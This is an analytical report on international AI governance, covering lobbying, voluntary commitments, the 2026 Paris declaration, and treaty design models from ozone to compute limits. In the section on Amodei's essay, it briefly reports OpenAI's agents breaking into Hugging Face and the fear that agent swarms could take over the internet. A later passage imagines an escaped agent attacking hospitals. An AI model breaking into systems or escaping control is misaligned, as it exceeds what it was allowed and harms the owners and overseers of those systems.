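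Companies also lobby against each other. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, an American political group that opposes strict AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safeguards.

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) compared what businesses and other groups told the EU in public consultations. All types of groups supported some regulation, but businesses were less worried about AI and wanted laxer rules. The difference was larger in countries with strong AI industries. If the same is true elsewhere, the governments with the most authority over frontier developers face the sharpest disagreement between industry and other groups.

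### From the commitments of 2023 to a slower pace

In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that a government agency should license the most capable models. That July, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including security testing before release and sharing information about risks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

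Companies have kept their voluntary promises on AI unevenly. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%. Some firms may have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so that figure may understate what they do.

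By May 2025 Altman had become much less keen on licensing, and he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Anthropic was friendlier to regulation, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 the company still saw transparency laws as the right place to start. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, later compared political institutions to Treebeard, a very slow character in *The Lord of the Rings*.

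Amodei's September essay asked for much more than transparency. It gave two reasons for slowing down: the faster progress, and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so they can check training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this alone.
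2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

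The White House accord two weeks later was more modest. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies are to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee evaluate the results. None of these measures slows development. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News) points out that it is not legally enforceable. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

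In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. In three years, at least one leading company had gone from promising to test its models to asking for a law that would slow it down.

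### Real concern and commercial advantage

Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule can help a leading company because the leader stays ahead if all developers slow down equally, and because compliance takes a larger share of small firms' revenue. An audit requirement that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but half at a start-up that earns $100 million.

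An AI company can sincerely fear an accident and also expect regulation to hurt its competitors more. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that bans on Sunday alcohol sales served both moral and financial interests. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because legal sellers had to close.

Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and his plan keeps American export controls on China. These terms give officials in China, or in Pakistan, which warned the UN about gatekeeping, a reason to suspect that the plan would keep the current leaders ahead. That doesn't show that the safety concern is false, since few companies would join a plan that ruined them.

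Commercial advantage is a harder explanation to apply to Altman's and Musk's support, because companies that are behind should oppose a rule that keeps them behind. They may share Amodei's concern, or they may have expected that no binding limit would follow. Amodei called for a slowdown after the Hugging Face break-in, and that timing also suggests real concern.

The sacrifices a company makes alone are better evidence of its motives than its essays. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. However, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company would provide stronger evidence by supporting a binding limit that was likely to make it lose the lead, or by continuing to hold back after a rival had overtaken it.

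### The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026

About fifty leaders, company executives and researchers joined the French president, Emmanuel Macron, for the Paris talks, many by video. Six states and ten companies signed the declaration that day. The copy that Canada's Prime Minister published also names four organisations: LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, which work on AI safety, and Ifri, a French foreign-policy institute.

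By the next day, when Government.nl posted the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined the original six states. This version names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese developer Sakana AI was on the Canadian list but is not on this one.

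The declaration gives each group different duties, some in firmer language than others:

| Signatories | What they commit to | What they only recognise or acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | The need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Developers | Disclosing capabilities, limits and known risks; being able to shut models down, even during training | The risk that people remove safeguards; the need for real-time monitoring and internal testing |
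| All of them | A common evaluation framework; publishing non-sensitive results; sharing information and early warnings | The value of better incident reporting and of exploring a cooperation mechanism |

Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. If a developer's home country has set none, this promise adds little. Companies must be able to shut down operations, but only those within their control, which excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models. Signatories support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". Stanciuc notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits. In that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, in which each company at least promised to define its own limits.

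The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, nor did any Chinese developer. Google and Meta had signed Trump's accord in September, so they may prefer making promises to their own government, or may not have wanted to go further than Washington. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts, which shows that American companies could sign without their government. Meta had also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, although Google had signed it.

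### Scientists and the International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it and provides the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. National governments, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers, who comment on drafts along with reviewers from companies and civil society. But governments don't nominate the writers, most of whom are researchers.

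Governments therefore have a voice in the report but cannot veto it. They can still withhold their support if they dislike the findings. TIME reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition after supporting the previous one.

The report makes no policy recommendations, so any influence on rules is indirect. Its main subjects include loss of control and the misuse of AI in hacking and biology, all of which appear in the Paris declaration. But several companies and governments were warning about the same dangers, so the overlap doesn't show that they were included because of the report. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, also endorsed the declaration, which makes his influence hard to separate from the report's.

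### Campaign groups from Bletchley to Geneva

Before the Bletchley summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that the event marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. A few critics, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, did attend. France consulted more widely before its 2025 summit, drawing responses from more than ten thousand people and about two hundred organisations.

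Two networks have long wanted to change the agenda as well as be invited to more discussions. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), founded in 1990, links groups that work on internet access and rights, many of them in developing countries. The Global Digital Justice Forum brings together development organisations, digital rights networks, feminist groups and corporate watchdogs. In the UN consultations on the Global Digital Compact in 2023, APC called for rules based on human rights and for support for community-run networks. The Forum wanted governments to curb the power of large technology companies and share the gains from data more fairly.

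These demands differ from those of LawZero and SaferAI, which worry mainly about what very capable models might do. A host can therefore invite civil society and still hear mostly from groups that share its priorities. The four organisations on the first Paris list had expertise in safety and security, and none campaigns mainly on labour, privacy or development.

The wording of international texts also favours some demands over others. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that documents from bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 describe AI as the start of a new era, as inevitable, and as a mixture of opportunities and risks. This makes it easier for a group to argue for safer or fairer AI than to argue that a government shouldn't use a particular system at all.

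The Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 was more open than the Bletchley summit, since any group could make a written submission. But all speakers from outside governments shared one hour. At two minutes each, thirty could have spoken, or one for every fifty submissions. Civil society may have had more effect on the co-chairs' decision to include human rights in their summary, though several governments had also asked for this.

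### Are states still the gatekeepers?

Natorski argues that states remain the decisive actors in setting agendas, negotiating texts and carrying them out, even in forums that invite everyone. If this is right, we would expect companies, experts and civil society to be heard before governments start to bargain and to lose access once they do.

Older institutions mostly fit this pattern. In *The Opening Up of International Organizations* (2013), Tallberg and three other political scientists studied 298 bodies within 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. Outside groups gained far more access over the period, but decision-making remained the stage of policymaking least open to them.

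In January 2023, Euractiv reported that the states negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention had also moved the drafting into a group without civil society, at the request of the United States. Campaign groups could still comment in the plenary. They mainly wanted companies to have the same duties as public authorities, but the final text lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. In 2024, internet pioneers including Tim Berners-Lee and Vint Cerf complained that governments were writing the Global Digital Compact largely by themselves.

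States could choose to give groups outside government a vote. At the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, each country sends two delegates for its government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate has a vote. Adopting a new labour convention takes two-thirds of the votes cast. If every delegate votes, governments have only half, so even when they all agree they need the support of at least a third of the employer and worker delegates. Governments nominate those delegates, but must do so in agreement with the main employers' and workers' organisations.

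Companies now fit the gatekeeping pattern less well than campaign groups do. In Washington and Paris, companies signed the final texts and took on most of the practical duties. Even where they are formally only consulted, they can get better access than others. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that model developers had separate workshops with the drafters of the EU's code of practice, while most other participants had far fewer opportunities to speak.

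Natorski's account ends in mid-2025, before the agreements in Washington and Paris. Governments still convened both meetings and decided whom to invite. But companies control access to the models, and governments need that access to check whether anyone is keeping the agreements.

### What would show influence

In *NGO Diplomacy* (2008), the political scientists Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell proposed studying influence by asking what would have happened if a group had not taken part. The case studies in their book conclude that campaigners had a strong influence on the 1994 convention on desertification, but affected the Kyoto climate talks mainly by shaping the process. For an AI text, convincing evidence would have four parts:

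1. A group asks for a specific change in writing.
2. The change appears in a later draft but not in an earlier one.
3. Negotiators or official records connect the change to the request.
4. No powerful government was already demanding the same thing.

Few cases have all four:

| Text | What outsiders wanted | What happened | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | OpenAI: general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk | Parliament's version didn't treat them that way | Moderate |
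| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic: fewer penalties before any harm occurs, and no new agency | Legislators made both changes | Strong |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Campaigners: equal duties for companies | States can choose how to cover companies | None on this point |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | APC: support for community networks | The text mentions "local network initiatives" | Weak |
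| Paris declaration, 2026 | No public request | "Verification" appears in some versions | Unknown |

The California case is the strongest because the bill's author, Scott Wiener, said the amendments addressed core concerns of Anthropic and others. The governor vetoed the bill anyway. In the European case, TIME obtained OpenAI's lobbying paper through freedom of information requests, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes. Legislators later added separate duties for general-purpose models, so any victory for the companies was partial.

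The Paris text shows that a change between drafts reveals little by itself about who asked for it. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy add verification to that list. Britain, which has its own testing institute and joined on or around the same day, might have asked for the addition, but so might a company, a researcher or another government.

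The best evidence in the table concerns companies' influence on domestic and European laws. Companies may have more influence there, but their influence is also easier to document because legislatures publish their drafts and journalists can request lobbying papers. UN negotiations leave fewer public records. No one appears to have published a study of who influenced the Global Dialogue's summary. Researchers could compare the summary with the 1,500 submissions, but they would also need the co-chairs' earlier drafts to find out which ideas came from outside.

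## Whether to start with a few states or with all of them

Amodei's plan for slowing down AI starts with companies in democracies and turns to authoritarian governments last, while the UN dialogue was open to all 193 members from the beginning. Anyone drafting an international rule on AI faces a similar choice. A few governments that want a strict rule can agree on one and let others join later, or all governments can negotiate from the start.

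### Starting strict and admitting others later

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that large organisations achieve deeper cooperation if they start small. *Depth* is how far an agreement makes its members depart from what they would have done anyway. Downs and his colleagues say the states keenest to cooperate should set the rules, then admit others as they become more willing.

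Suppose five states are negotiating how strictly to test frontier models. On a scale from 0 to 10, they want a strictness of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. All members must apply the same rule, and a simple majority decides. If all five start together, the rule is 6, because a majority would vote against anything stricter or laxer. If the strictest three start alone, the rule is 8 for the same reason.

Starting with three states achieves no more in total at first than starting with all five. Five states at 6 add up to 30, and so do three states at 8 plus two outsiders at their preferred levels of 2 and 4. The total rises to 34 when the outsider at 4 joins and moves to 8, and to 40 when the last state does the same.

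A state joins if it would lose less as a member, with the rule at 8, than as an outsider. Say a member loses one point for each step between the rule and the level it wants, while an outsider loses 1.6 points for each member of the group, perhaps because members won't sell chips to outsiders. When the group has three members, the state that wants 4 would lose 4 points by joining and 4.8 by staying out, so it joins. The state that wants 2 would lose 6 points by joining, so it stays out at first. Once the group has four members, it would lose 6.4 points by staying out, so it joins too.

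But newcomers with votes can dilute the rule:

| Members, by the strictness they want | Rule if a simple majority can change it | Rule if changing it takes two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 8 (a tie changes nothing) | 8 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 8 |

Under a simple majority, the two outsiders would benefit from applying together, and the founder that wanted 6 from the start has a reason to admit them. A two-thirds requirement prevents this. The founders could also wait until the applicants want something closer to 8, as Downs and colleagues recommend, or give newcomers no vote on the founding rule. The European Union makes applicants adopt its existing law before they join and gives them a full vote afterwards.

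These safeguards put newcomers at a disadvantage. Newcomers may have votes but be unable to change the rule they most object to, or they may wait a long time to join. China applied to rejoin the world trade system in 1986 but didn't enter the World Trade Organization until December 2001, and it had to accept several obligations that the founding members didn't have.

The total is also a poor measure of success if one careless laboratory could cause a disaster that spreads across borders, because success then depends on the laxest state. Starting with all states raises the lowest level of strictness from 2 to 6 at once, while starting with a few leaves it at 2 until the last state joins.

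### Different duties for different members

Gilligan (2004, *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*) argues that the trade-off between many members and deep cooperation comes from assuming that all members must follow the same rule. If the founders can keep a strictness of 8 for themselves and ask the most reluctant state for only 3, admitting that state gives them no reason to loosen their own commitments.

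Gilligan shows this with a model of five polluting states, one of which proposes a treaty. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit and the reluctant fifth would emit 2. The model gives these emissions:

| | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the reluctant state |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing state | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the other three willing states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Reluctant state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
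| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Leaving the reluctant state out of the treaty raises the other states' combined emissions as well as its own. If it joins and cuts its emissions, the other states benefit, so the proposer can ask them for larger cuts without their rejecting the treaty.

One weakness is that the reluctant state would be even better off outside the treaty, where it would still benefit from everyone else's cuts. Gilligan avoids this by assuming that no treaty starts until every invited state accepts, but acknowledges that real treaties rarely work this way. The model also assumes that states know what the others want. In practice, a government could seek lighter duties by exaggerating its reluctance. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same terms is wasteful because compliance costs differ, but that tailoring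 terms through separate deals requires many more negotiations.

Research on other agreements doesn't settle the dispute. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups of states make shallower initial trade deals, but they expect no such effect in follow-up deals. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) call the supposed dilemma too simple because depth has several dimensions. For example, an agreement can be very specific without being strictly enforced.

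For AI, the answer probably depends on the duty. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off remains where members need a single policy, as in a currency union. Duties to pay into a fund, report incidents or build a testing institute could easily vary by state. A ceiling on training is harder to vary if a dangerous model trained in one state could harm people in every other. A higher ceiling for the current leaders would also be the gatekeeping that Pakistan warned about.

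### Who counts as affected

Small founding groups also raise a question of legitimacy. Tallberg and colleagues divide the democratic ideal into access to political power and the exercise of that power. The access part holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, which philosophers call the *all-affected principle*. A group of two or ten governments seems to violate this principle when it writes rules for a technology used worldwide.

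But the principle leaves open who is affected. A limit on frontier training directly binds only the few countries where companies do it. Barbados isn't one of them, yet an escaped agent could break into its hospitals' computers, and a strict limit could deprive the country of a cheap and useful model. The philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) pointed out that the principle is also circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. His solution was to include everyone any possible decision might affect, which could mean everyone in the world.

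Another solution is to give people power in proportion to their stakes, but there is no agreed way to compare an American company's lost revenue with a clinic's lost translation system. Giving every state one vote doesn't solve this either, because the principle is about people, and India has more than 100,000 times as many people as Tuvalu.

Supporters of wide participation also make the practical claim that states comply less with rules they had no part in writing. An experiment by the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) provides some evidence for this among individuals. People cooperated more under a rule their group had voted for than under the same rule imposed by a computer. However, governments have more at stake than participants in a laboratory game.

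The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is a counterexample. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of those on its published lists of weak performers. Market pressure can evidently make outsiders pass laws. Making the laws work is harder, and the task force's reviews show that countries often do this badly. Its own members do too, so exclusion can't be the only reason for poor compliance. Exclusion probably matters most when outsiders can pass a law to please the founders and then quietly neglect it.

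### The Montreal Protocol and its fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly CFCs, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Gilligan reports that it took effect in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, but that these members accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption.

The Montreal Protocol gave its members different duties from the start. Rich countries had to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s, while developing countries that used little got ten extra years. Members also had to stop trading in CFCs with non-members. Even so, China and India stayed out, objecting that rich countries had caused the damage and that substitutes would be expensive. Both used few CFCs at the time, but their growing demand for refrigerators could have offset much of the rich countries' cuts.

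In London in 1990, the members created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It was to have $160 million for its first three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that runs the fund. The members also changed how they vote on tighter limits. These votes had required two-thirds of the members, together accounting for at least half of CFC consumption. The London amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities of developing and developed countries.

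The Montreal Protocol's rules became stricter as its membership grew. In London, the rich countries agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and later moved the date up to 1996. Every UN member had joined by 2009. This fits Gilligan's argument, because the protocol gave members different duties, but Downs and colleagues can point out that it began with a small group. The protocol is weaker evidence on whether exclusion reduces compliance, since the original talks were open to all states and China and India stayed out by choice.

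Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute, so those two states alone could start a limit on training with about the same coverage as the ozone treaty had at first. But two features of the ozone case may be missing. Most developing countries couldn't threaten to undo a limit on frontier training, as China and India could with CFCs, so they would have less power to demand a fund. Chemical companies also soon had substitutes for CFCs to sell, whereas a company that gives up training a frontier model has no obvious replacement.

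### Certification with trade penalties

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. A country would pass if it had adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them. The system would work like this:

1. A group of like-minded states founds the organisation and agrees on standards. For example, each country might have to license companies that train models with more than 10^24 operations, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
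2. The organisation audits each country's laws and regulators.
3. Members refuse imports of AI products whose supply chains include an uncertified country, and refuse to export chips and other inputs to such countries.
4. In the strongest version, members must write these trade bans into their own law to keep their certificates.

Civil aviation has a similar system, in which a UN agency audits countries' safety oversight and the United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short. Punishment usually requires members to act, but the fourth step makes it happen unless they act to stop it. But Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of one key state could lead others to leave or weaken their bans.

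Under one proposal, frontier and non-frontier states would design the organisation together, with input from all UN members, but a smaller group could start in parallel. The smaller group could act sooner, and the possibility that it would go ahead without the others might help the larger talks reach agreement. Gruber described the same kind of pressure in trade talks. The organisation could also monitor companies on behalf of poorer countries that couldn't afford a capable regulator.

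However, a country could be certified as meeting every standard and still have no seat on the board. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some seats for the most advanced AI states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear states, so that the seats would change hands as countries' capabilities shift. They want non-frontier states to keep a voice but don't specify how many seats those states would have.

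The trade penalties could also become less effective if the ranking changed. If an uncertified China took the lead, members that banned its products would lose access to the best models, while China would have less need of their chips. Open-weight models are a problem even without such a change, because customs checks can't stop people from downloading them.

### A US–China agreement that others join

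Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose starting with the two leading powers. The proposal, from MIRI, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues' example would require a licence. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Members would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

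The United States and China would still need other countries to cooperate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also cite a finding that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take less than 10^22 in just over four years, and a developer could train it without seeking permission. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well as computing power.

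The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but Scher and colleagues want few parties to be able to amend the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. Most countries would therefore have to obey limits they couldn't vote on. States that refused to join would face export controls and possibly sanctions, and the members could take stronger measures against a project that approached superintelligence. Because most newcomers would have no vote, the founders would avoid the dilution in the five-state example.

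This agreement mainly tries to prevent changes in the ranking, by forbidding anyone to train a more capable general model. If a third state came close anyway, the Council would have to admit it or stop it. The greater danger is a change before the agreement exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the veil of uncertainty to the two powers. Each would value a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources more than a 20% chance of controlling everything, so they could agree to share, but only until one of them has won. Neither has a similar reason to insure itself against countries that are unlikely to win, so an early bargain could be fair to both powers and still offer other countries very little.

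The two governments are far from such an agreement. Their incident channel, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares to a nuclear hotline, doesn't limit what anyone may build. They have also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military AI decisions, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

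### A universal convention

President Erdoğan's proposal for a UN convention on AI would presumably let every state negotiate and vote from the start. This comes closest to the all-affected principle, at least for governments. But without the United States and China, a convention would cover less than a fifth of the world's AI compute, and a text weak enough to attract both might not limit anything.

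The UN climate convention of 1992 shows how a treaty that starts with only some states can become outdated. It listed the richer countries that were to act first, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits only for countries on a similar list. China wasn't on either list and became the largest emitter in the following decade. The United States never ratified the protocol, partly because it exempted large developing countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead lets each government set its own target.

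A list of frontier AI states could go out of date much faster. A convention could avoid this by attaching the heavier duties to an activity, such as training a model above a certain size. The duties would then apply to any country where a company carried out that activity.

States could start with a universal agreement and still form a smaller group with stricter rules. They could first adopt a *framework convention*, which sets general duties, and those willing to go further could then add protocols. The Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention of 1985, which set no limits on CFCs.

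| | Who writes the first rules | When others gain a vote | If the ranking of AI powers changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A group of like-minded states, or frontier and other states together | With a board seat, which certification doesn't guarantee | Some seats move to the new leaders, but penalties weaken if a leader is outside |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | If the Council admits them, mainly because of their power or leverage | The agreement tries to prevent it, and the Council admits or stops a third power |
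| Universal convention | All states that take part | From the start | Fixed lists go out of date, while duties tied to an activity move with it |

States that join late have good reason to distrust a promise of future votes, because the founders may no longer need them when it is time to keep it. The founding text could therefore give each newcomer a vote on the day it joins and set a date for reviewing the rules. It could also require the ozone members' double majority for every change in the rules. In the five-state example, any change would then need a majority of the three founders and a majority of the newcomers. The one founder that wants 6 couldn't weaken the rule with only the newcomers' help, and the founders couldn't tighten it against the newcomers' wishes.
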